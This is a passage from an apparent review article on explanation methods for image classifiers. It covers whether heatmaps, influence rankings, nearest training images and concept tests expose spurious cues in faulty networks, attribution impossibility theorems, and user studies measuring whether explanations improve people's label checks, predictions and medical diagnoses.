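| Faulty network on a tagged image, and the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Faulty and normal networks on an image without the tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Normal network on a tagged image, and the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The first row shows that the maps marked the tag fairly well when the image contained it. The second row represents a tester who has only untagged images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal the fault in this situation. By their rule of thumb, however, values from 0.2 to 0.4 mean weak similarity, so three of the four methods did give noticeably different maps for the faulty network. Still, a tester seldom has a normal network for comparison, and a map can differ from the normal network's map without looking wrong.

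In the third row, the maps also marked the tag, though less clearly, for a network that didn't use it. A highlighted tag is therefore a reason to test the network without the tag, not proof that the network relies on it. The maps didn't reliably show the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about that cue.

The 2022 study also ranked training images by influence. It computed influence on a simpler linear model that imitated each network, because estimates for deep networks can be inaccurate. When the test image contained the cue, more of the top-ranked training images contained it too, for all three cues, including the blur. When the test image lacked the cue, faulty and normal networks did not differ significantly in how often the top-ranked images had the right label. For both heatmaps and influence rankings, the result therefore depended on choosing a test image that contained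 the cue.

The success with blur calls for some caution. Adebayo and colleagues describe putting the tag on every X-ray of the pre-puberty class. If every image of a class has a cue, any ranking that favours that class will return images with the cue, even if it measures influence badly. The top-ranked images also have the right label, which may reassure a tester who hasn't noticed the cue.

Finally, 200 people rated dog-breed classifiers on the same 1-to-5 scale. The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible false cues. They tested SmoothGrad, influential training images and TCAV, which measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept that the user defines with example images.

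| Explanation | Normal, not warned | Normal, warned | Faulty, not warned | Faulty, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Only people who had both the warning and TCAV rejected the faulty classifier. SmoothGrad lowered the faulty classifier's median rating from 4 to 3 and left the normal one's at 4, so the heatmaps raised some doubt. The influential images led to a rating of 3 for both classifiers, so they didn't help participants tell the two apart. TCAV had an advantage because someone has to name the concept before TCAV can test it.

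*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replies to *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective*, published the same year. It proposes a measure that can compare all types of explanation when the cue is unknown, and argues that some may be effective.

### Cues without a location

Some cues have no specific location in the image. Suppose a classifier's score for "dog" is the average redness of all the pixels, because the dog photographs in its training set had a warm tint. The gradient is the same at every pixel, so a gradient map is one flat colour. Integrated gradients with a black baseline gives each pixel a value proportional to its redness. If a dog's coat has a redness of 0.8 and the background 0.2, each coat pixel appears four times as important as a background pixel. This second map looks like a sensible explanation of "dog", although the classifier would give the same score to a brick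 wall with the same average redness.

Blur and texture are also hard to identify from a highlighted region. A highlight on a blurred background looks the same whether the network responded to the blur or to the objects in the background. *GANterfactual* describes a pneumonia classifier whose decisions depended on how cloudy certain areas of the lung looked. Healthy lungs are clear in the same places where diseased lungs are cloudy, so LIME and LRP maps marked those places in both cases. Participants predicted the classifier's answers significantly better when they saw altered X-rays with more or less cloudiness.

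Similar training images might reveal a tint more easily, because an embedding describes the whole picture and a person can notice a tint shared by a whole row of images. This requires a test image with the tint and a layer that still represents it. It also helps if the cue is fairly rare within the class. If a fifth of the dog photographs have a warm tint, three chosen at random will all have it only 0.8% of the time, so a row of three tinted neighbours would be striking. If 95% have the tint, three random photographs will all have it 86% of the time, so the same row would be very little evidence. In that case, it is better to search all classes and check whether the neighbours include tinted photographs of other animals.

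People also have to be able to see the cue, and slight blurring or traces of image compression may be invisible in a row of small pictures. The 2022 study ranked images by influence rather than retrieving neighbours by embedding, so it doesn't directly test this use of neighbours.

### Clinicians and deliberately biased models

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether clinicians notice when a heatmap shows a model using the wrong evidence. In an online survey, 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states estimated how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were in patients with acute respiratory failure. Each judged two cases without a model, three with an ordinary model and three with a biased one. A random half also saw heatmaps over the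 chest X-rays.

The biased models followed simple false rules. For example, one gave a high probability of pneumonia if the patient was 80 or older. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the researchers had trained it to predict age and presented it as a predictor of pneumonia. Its heatmaps marked signs of age such as low bone density, well away from the lungs. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had meant these maps to be obviously wrong and expected clinicians to disregard the predictions.

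Heatmaps mostly didn't prevent biased models from making clinicians less accurate. Without any model, clinicians were 73.0% accurate. The biased models lowered this by 11.3 percentage points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them. The difference of 2.3 points was not significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The heatmaps may have helped somewhat, but even a benefit of 7.2 points would be smaller than the 11.3-point loss. Most of the loss without heatmaps came from diagnosing conditions that patients didn't have.

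These maps did mark areas unrelated to the disease, so the failure was in how people used them. A clinician has to know that a heatmap should mark the lungs, notice that it marks the bones and reject a confident prediction. The results may not hold on a hospital ward, since this was an online survey of fairly young participants (median age 34). Clinicians with more training in reading such maps might do better.

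### Opposite behaviour, same attribution

Even an expert can't answer some questions from a heatmap. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, such as integrated gradients and Shapley values. Under linearity, if a score is a sum of separate terms, one for each pixel, a pixel's importance depends only on its own term.

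The four toy models below each take a single pixel as input, with brightness 0.5 in the image and 0 in the black baseline. Their scores change linearly between the values shown.

| Model | Score at 0 | At 0.4 | At 0.5 (the image) | At 0.6 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 |

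With only one pixel, completeness fixes its attribution as the score at the image minus the score at the baseline. The attribution is therefore 0.5 for models A, B and C, even though brightening the pixel slightly raises A's score, lowers B's and leaves C's unchanged. Model D behaves exactly like A near the image, but its attribution is zero because its score at the baseline differs from A's. By linearity, adding more pixels with their own separate terms wouldn't change these results.

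The theorem makes two assumptions. The pixel must be able to vary continuously around its value in the image, with some of the baseline outside the range of changes in question. And the type of model must be flexible enough to behave in any chosen way near the image and differently elsewhere, which ordinary neural networks with ReLUs are. Suppose a user wants to know whether a network responds to small changes in a watermark, and decides by any rule that uses only the attributions. Let sensitivity be the rule's lowest chance of flagging a network that does respond, and specificity its lowest chance of clearing one that doesn't. Then

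specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip reaches this limit, with a ½ chance of flagging a responsive network and a ½ chance of clearing any other. If a rule always flags at least 90% of the responsive networks, it cannot be guaranteed to clear more than 10% of the others.

This worst-case result doesn't show that networks trained on real photographs resemble the awkward examples, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of three image sets (MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10) and changed single pixels by up to 10% of their range. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing at predicting how the output would respond, as were gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which the theorem doesn't cover. A single pixel rarely matters much to an image classifier, so the experiment is weaker evidence about a tag that covers hundreds of pixels. The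 theorem, however, also extends to groups of pixels.

The theorem doesn't make the attributions wrong either. Turning the pixel black lowers the scores of A, B and C by exactly 0.5, as their attributions indicate. The gradient instead describes small changes. Its values of 1, −1, 0 and 1 are correct for such changes in all four models, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it always works for changes that are small enough. But for model C, the gradient doesn't show that turning the pixel black would remove the whole score.

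False cues occur together with the real feature, as the tag does with the horse. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that if two equally good models rely on such correlated features in opposite orders of importance, no single ranking of the features can be faithful to both. A heatmap showing that one network doesn't use the tag is therefore little evidence about whether the network from the next training run will.

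### Asking the model directly

The theorem leaves open the option of changing the image and looking at the score. Suppose the score can't change faster than L per unit of brightness, and a user wants to know whether raising a pixel by up to δ ever changes the score by at least ε. If it does so somewhere, the score must also differ from its original value for a distance of about ε/L on each side. A random test value then finds a change with a probability of about 2ε/(Lδ), and n tests find one with a probability of

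1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five tests are enough for a 92% chance of detection, and they never flag a pixel that has no effect. The number of model runs needed grows very quickly with the number of pixels that can change together. For ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues need about 20,000 runs for a sensitivity above 90%.

Testing a specific suspicion takes far fewer runs. Adding the source tag to the Ferrari took one, and Adebayo and colleagues' check for faulty networks repeats the same idea over many images. When a cue is added rather than removed, nobody has to decide what to put in its place. The test does require an idea of what the cue is, which a heatmap or a row of similar training images can suggest.

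Researchers can also test directly whether a network relies on the right evidence, as Jaheen did by filling in the cancers on mammograms. The classifiers relied less on the cancers in dense breasts, even after Jaheen adjusted for cancer type. They were also less accurate on dense breasts, with an average AUC of 0.755 compared with 0.820 on others (AUC is the chance that a random malignant image gets a higher score than a random benign one). This points to a weakness in the classifiers themselves, which a badly placed heatmap alone could not have established.

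Jaheen's classifiers and those in both of Adebayo and colleagues' studies of faulty models were convolutional networks. There is little evidence yet on whether explanations reveal false cues in vision transformers or large pretrained models. Transformers may be harder to check because they mix information between patches, so a map drawn from the later layers could mark a husky even though the evidence came from the snow behind it.

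## Do people make better decisions with these explanations?

People use explanations of image classifiers for at least three kinds of decision. Someone checking a label decides whether it is right, an engineer predicts what the classifier will do with other images, and a doctor makes a diagnosis with the classifier's output as advice. Experiments on whether explanations help have produced conflicting results, partly because they tested different decisions.

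### Judging whether a label is right

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, asked 320 people to check the labels of a ResNet-34. About half judged ImageNet photographs and half judged photographs of 120 dog breeds. For each of 30 test images, participants saw the photograph, the network's label and its confidence, and then said whether the label was correct. One group saw nothing else. The others also saw one of these explanations:

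- A Grad-CAM map.
- A map from a mask search for regions that keep the class score high.
- A heatmap from a program that marks the most conspicuous object in a photograph and doesn't use the classifier at all.
- The three nearest training images from the predicted class, by distance between embeddings in the last convolutional layer.

| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
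|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.44% | 61.71% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.58% | 60.56% |
| Mask search | 73.85% | 56.67% |
| Conspicuous object | 72.06% | 61.67% |
| Three nearest training images | 76.08% | 57.20% |

On ImageNet, people shown the nearest training images did significantly better than people shown Grad-CAM or the conspicuous-object map. People shown Grad-CAM did almost no better than those shown only the confidence score. On dog breeds, the order reversed, and both the training images and the mask search made people significantly less accurate than the confidence score alone.

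The network had labelled a third of the test images correctly and another third incorrectly. The rest were adversarial images, which the researchers had altered slightly to make the network mislabel them. Someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67%. All the ImageNet groups scored higher than that, but none of the dog groups did.

The training images probably helped because they showed what the predicted class looks like. In one example, the network labelled a bee eater as a lorikeet. The lorikeets in the retrieved images had a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the photograph lacked, so a participant could see that the label was wrong. Grad-CAM, by contrast, often marked the main object whether the label was right or wrong. Comparing the birds lets a participant check the label, but may not show them why the network chose it.

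All participants, including those given only the confidence score, saw a definition and three random training images of the predicted class before each question. The benefit on ImageNet therefore came from seeing closer matches, such as a photograph of a cauldron in a very similar scene. The experiment had no group shown neighbours chosen by another program, which would have been the counterpart to the conspicuous-object map, so it can't show whether the neighbours had to come from the classifier's own embeddings.

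When the network confused two similar dog breeds, the closest matches could mislead participants because they often looked almost identical to the dog in the photograph. Participants who saw the matches rejected 33% of the network's ordinary mistakes, while those who saw only the confidence score rejected 42%.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether maps that locate the object well are more useful. For correctly labelled photographs, they correlated three localisation scores with how often participants judged the label correctly. The highest correlation was 0.22, for Grad-CAM on ImageNet. For Grad-CAM on dogs, and for the mask search on both sets, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07. These weak correlations are unsurprising, because participants could recognise the object in the photograph even when the map missed it.

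### Heatmaps against prototypes

People who already know what a bee eater looks like can judge a label without using the explanation. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues prevented this by hiding the class names and using bird species that most people can't tell apart. Their 950 participants, in 19 groups of 50, judged four types of explanation. Two were heatmaps, one from Grad-CAM and one from BagNet, a network that adds up evidence from small regions. The other two, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, compared parts of the photograph with learned patches of training images. ProtoTree does this in a series of yes-or-no comparisons.

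In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. In the other, they saw explanations for four possible classes and picked the correct class. The last column of the table covers only photographs the network classified correctly.

| Explanation | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Correct class picked from four |
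|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

Participants accepted most of the wrong predictions, whichever explanation they saw. With Grad-CAM, they accepted wrong predictions nearly as often as right ones.

Grad-CAM did much better when participants could compare four maps, but only if the network was right. When it was wrong, participants picked the correct class 26.4% of the time, about the same as random guessing. But when Kim and colleagues asked which class the network had predicted in those cases, 53.6% of the answers were right. The maps apparently helped people recognise the network's prediction, which led them to the correct class only when that prediction was right.

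The comparison between heatmaps and prototypes is less clear than it appears in the table, because each method explained a different network. Kim and colleagues also simplified the prototype explanations considerably, after pilot studies showed that the full versions overwhelmed people. Even with the simplified versions, participants' judgments of which patches looked alike often differed from the networks' ratings. For ProtoTree, the correlation between participants' similarity ratings and the network's was only 0.06.

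### Agreement helps when the classifier is usually right

An explanation that makes people more willing to agree with a classifier will help if the classifier is usually right and hurt if it is usually wrong. If p is the share of labels that are right, a person's accuracy is

p × (share of right labels accepted) + (1 − p) × (share of wrong labels rejected)

Nguyen and colleagues recalculated their results for natural photographs using the proportions of easy and hard images in the original collections, and the dog result reversed again. People shown the nearest training images did best, with 82.9% accuracy, slightly better than the 81.1% of an automatic rule that accepted any label with at least 50% confidence. People shown heatmaps or only the confidence score did worse than the rule.

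In about 71% of these dog photographs, the network gave the right label with high confidence. People who saw the training images accepted 97.5% of these labels, while people who saw only the confidence score accepted 86.7%. This difference alone adds more than seven percentage points to overall accuracy. The same readiness to agree had lowered their accuracy when two thirds of the labels were wrong.

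Heatmaps also look better after this recalculation, at least on ImageNet. People with heatmaps reached up to 88.8%, compared with 84.8% for people with only the confidence score and 80.8% for an automatic rule. People beat the rule by about six to eight points with each of the three heatmaps, even the one that ignored the classifier, so some of the benefit may come from drawing attention to the object.

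Showing people the alternatives can make them less ready to agree. *PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) asked 60 people to check bird labels, half of which were wrong. One group saw five neighbours from the predicted class, and the other saw one neighbour from each of the five classes the network ranked most likely.

| | Five neighbours from the predicted class | One neighbour from each of five classes |
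|---|---|---|
| Right labels accepted | 90.99% | 79.78% |
| Wrong labels rejected | 22.28% | 49.31% |
| All judgments correct | 54.55% | 64.58% |

Seeing similar species made people doubt the network more, so they caught over twice as many mistakes but also rejected more correct labels. By the formula above, people would be equally accurate with either display if about 71% of the labels were right. The actual classifier was right on 88.6% of its test images, so accepting every label would give 88.6% accuracy. If people responded to each kind of image as they did in the experiment, they would do worse than that with both displays, reaching 83% with neighbours from the predicted class and 76% with neighbours from several classes.

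This calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious. In medical screening, for example, missing a classifier's error may do far more harm than rechecking a correct result, in which case showing several classes could be better. People might also behave differently after learning how often the classifier is right.

The typical class examples chosen by Ford and Keane's method helped people recognise wrong labels without making them doubt correct ones. 98 people who didn't know the Kannada script saw 36 digits, half of them misclassified, and rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed with each label. The average rating for wrong labels was 2.49 in the group shown typical examples and 2.83 in the group shown ordinary neighbours, while their ratings for correct labels were almost the same (4.33 and 4.35).

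Overall, people's judgments were correct 70% of the time with typical examples and 65% with ordinary neighbours, and those shown typical examples also answered faster (12.9 seconds per digit against 15.7). Neither result shows how well people would have done without examples. Centred digits on a plain background are also unusually easy to compare with a typical example, and photographs may be harder.

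### Predicting what the classifier will do

Asking people to predict a classifier's output is a more direct test of whether they understand it, but an experiment can easily end up testing something else. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), which studied models of text and tables, sets out four precautions. People should see explanations for different examples from the ones they predict, so that the explanations don't give away the answers. A comparison group should see the same examples without explanations. The test should balance cases where the model is right with cases where it is wrong, because otherwise people can do well by giving the true label. And people should have to answer every question, even when an explanation seems not to apply.

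In experiments by Colin and colleagues, heatmaps helped people predict the answers of some classifiers but not others. Im and colleagues tested a different kind of prediction and found no significant benefit. They asked 43 people with some experience of machine learning whether a network that detects buses and trains would change its answer if a large rectangle of the photograph was blurred. Participants were right 56.9% of the time without heatmaps, and between 58% and 65% of the time with heatmaps from SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM.

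In a second task, participants chose which of two networks was more likely to classify a photograph correctly. One network had been trained on wrong labels and mostly detected cars. The researchers also drew artificial maps by simple rules, so that the difference between the two maps always revealed the right choice. Participants' accuracy was 67.8% without maps and 75.6% with the artificial maps, which they could see for every test image.

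Each group had only about six people, and the margins of error were around ten percentage points, so the experiment could easily have missed a useful benefit. Anyone who had worked out how to read the artificial maps could have scored 100%, but participants averaged far less, even after seeing 32 training examples. Their written comments show that they interpreted the maps in many different ways.

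The maps may have distracted people from simpler clues. In the blurring task, the network's answer hardly ever changed if it had found no bus or train in the original photograph. Five of the six people without maps mentioned this pattern, but only about one in eight of those with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM did. The numbers are small, but they suggest that people who study individual maps may pay less attention to how the classifier behaves across many images.

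Kim and colleagues found a similar difficulty with BagNet. This network always predicts the class with the strongest heatmap, so participants asked to identify its prediction only had to pick the strongest of four maps. On birds, they succeeded 50.4% of the time when the network was right and 30.0% when it was wrong. The maps for the leading classes probably looked too similar to tell apart.

Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, asked people to judge a classifier's accuracy instead of its answer to a single image. The 166 participants had degrees in information or communication technology. For each of 12 ImageNet classes, they saw three photographs with saliency maps. They then estimated what percentage of that class's images a ResNet-50 would classify correctly, and predicted which of six other photographs it would get right.

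| Map | Average error in estimated accuracy | Wrong predictions for single photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 18.1 percentage points | 37% |
| Guided backpropagation | 20.3 percentage points | 39% |
| LIME | 21.3 percentage points | 40% |

Participants estimated accuracy significantly better with Grad-CAM than with either of the other two methods. For single photographs, Grad-CAM was significantly better than LIME but not the third method. The differences were small, and every group had a map, so the experiment doesn't show that any of the maps helped.

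Kares and colleagues also computed seven automatic scores for the maps. Guided backpropagation came first on four of them, including deletion, although Grad-CAM was more useful to people. People sometimes made better estimates with maps that scored worse. For example, they did better with Grad-CAM and LIME maps that changed more when the image changed slightly. With Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, people made better estimates when more of the map's importance was inside the object's box, whereas Nguyen and colleagues found only weak correlations. However, the two studies asked for different judgments, and the associations that Kares and colleagues found rest on only 12 classes, so a few unusual classes could have produced them.

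### Inspecting products and making diagnoses

Heatmaps help most clearly when people are looking for something small. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 48 workers at a Siemens factory and 113 radiologists in the United States. The workers had about ten seconds to inspect each of 200 circuit board images for defects, and the radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Everyone saw a score from an AI system, and a random half also saw a heatmap.

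The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of faulty and faultless cases that people identified correctly. Only 28 of the boards had defects and only seven of the X-rays showed lesions, so people could have scored well on ordinary accuracy by approving everything.

| | Workers, score only | Workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
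| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Right AI predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The workers found more defects with heatmaps and took no longer. The radiologists did not find more lesions, so their improvement came entirely from fewer false alarms. Judging by the figures, they wrongly reported a lesion in about 32% of clear X-rays without heatmaps and 23% with them. This reduction is still valuable because a false alarm can lead to an unnecessary scan.

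Senoner and colleagues attribute the improvement to people following the AI more often when it was right and overruling it more often when it was wrong. The factory workers did both, but the radiologists overruled fewer wrong predictions with heatmaps. That difference is uncertain, because the published accuracy figures imply that the AI was wrong on only five of the 50 X-rays. Still, it doesn't support the idea that heatmaps help radiologists recognise the AI's mistakes. In the survey by Jabbour and colleagues, heatmaps also mostly failed to protect clinicians from deliberately biased models.

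The factory workers may have done better because the heatmaps showed them where to look, not because they understood the AI's reasoning. The heatmaps marked places where a board differed from a faultless one, so a worker could look there and see that a component was missing. Senoner and colleagues did not test whether a heatmap from a separate defect detector would have helped just as much.

A 2024 experiment had 220 US physicians diagnose eight chest X-rays with simulated AI advice, which was right in six cases and wrong in two. One group saw boxes around the suspicious areas, and the other saw a typical X-ray of the suggested condition from another patient.

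When the advice was right, physicians were 92.8% accurate with boxes and 85.3% with a similar case. When it was wrong, they were 23.6% accurate with boxes and 26.1% with a similar case, a difference that was not significant. Boxes show where to look on the patient's X-ray, which a similar case from another patient does not, and they helped most with findings that are easy to overlook. For a broken rib, 64% of physicians gave the right diagnosis with a box and 46% with a similar case.

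The physicians knew what a fracture looks like and needed to find it, whereas ImageNet participants could usually find the object without help and needed to know whether it belonged to the named class. This difference may explain why the ImageNet result, where similar images were more useful than heatmaps, seems to contradict this one.

The physicians also accepted advice more quickly when it came with boxes, whether the advice was right or wrong. Radiologists had made both the boxes and the comparisons by hand to imitate a very good AI system, so the experiment tests two ways of presenting an explanation, not whether real heatmaps or retrieved similar images are faithful. No group received advice without an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether either format was better than no explanation.

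### How much expertise matters

Even people who know how explanations work seem to need a suitable one. Nguyen and colleagues repeated their ImageNet test with 11 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in machine learning and computer vision. The six who saw nearest training images were 76.7% accurate, and the five who saw Grad-CAM were 68.0% accurate. Untrained participants had similar accuracy with each type of explanation. With so few experts, the gap between the two groups is only a rough estimate.

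Knowledge of the subject should matter more, but Nguyen and colleagues' data give only limited support to their suggestion that a lack of it explains the poor results on dogs. Before each question, participants said whether they already knew the class. They were up to six percentage points more accurate on ImageNet classes they knew, but almost no more accurate on dog breeds they knew. People may overestimate how well they know a breed, or the breeds may be too similar for casual knowledge to help.

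Non-experts can benefit from a heatmap if the fault is easy to recognise once they look at it. Senoner and colleagues repeated the circuit-board experiment with people recruited online, whose balanced accuracy rose by 6.3 percentage points, compared with 7.7 for the factory workers. A lung lesion is much harder for an untrained person to recognise, so this result may not carry over to medicine.

In the experiment with 220 physicians, non-radiologists who received correct advice did better with boxes than with a similar case only when the AI reported high confidence. For radiologists who received correct advice, boxes had a significant advantage only when the AI reported low confidence. This may be because non-radiologists relied on the AI's confidence to decide whether to believe a box, while radiologists could judge the marked area themselves.

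### Trust and preference

People like having explanations even when they gain little from them. Kim and colleagues asked participants how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be before they would choose it over one with explanations. The average answer was 6.2 percentage points for identifying birds, 8.2 for an automatic grocery checkout and 10.9 for a self-driving car. After finishing the task, participants rated their understanding of the explanations at 3.8 out of 5. The rating fell to 3.5 when they learned their scores, and several said they had expected to do better.

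Such ratings are a poor substitute for measuring performance. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, people's ratings of an explanation's quality did not predict whether it helped them work out how the model would respond to an altered input. Ford and Keane's typical examples improved people's judgments without significantly changing their trust or satisfaction. When the AI's advice was right, the physicians who saw boxes were more accurate than those who saw a similar case, but they did not rate the advice as significantly more useful.

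Kares and colleagues found no significant differences in satisfaction or trust between Grad-CAM, LIME and guided backpropagation. Average trust in the maps, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.35 for Grad-CAM and 3.34 for guided backpropagation, whose maps look much the same when the model's weights are randomized.
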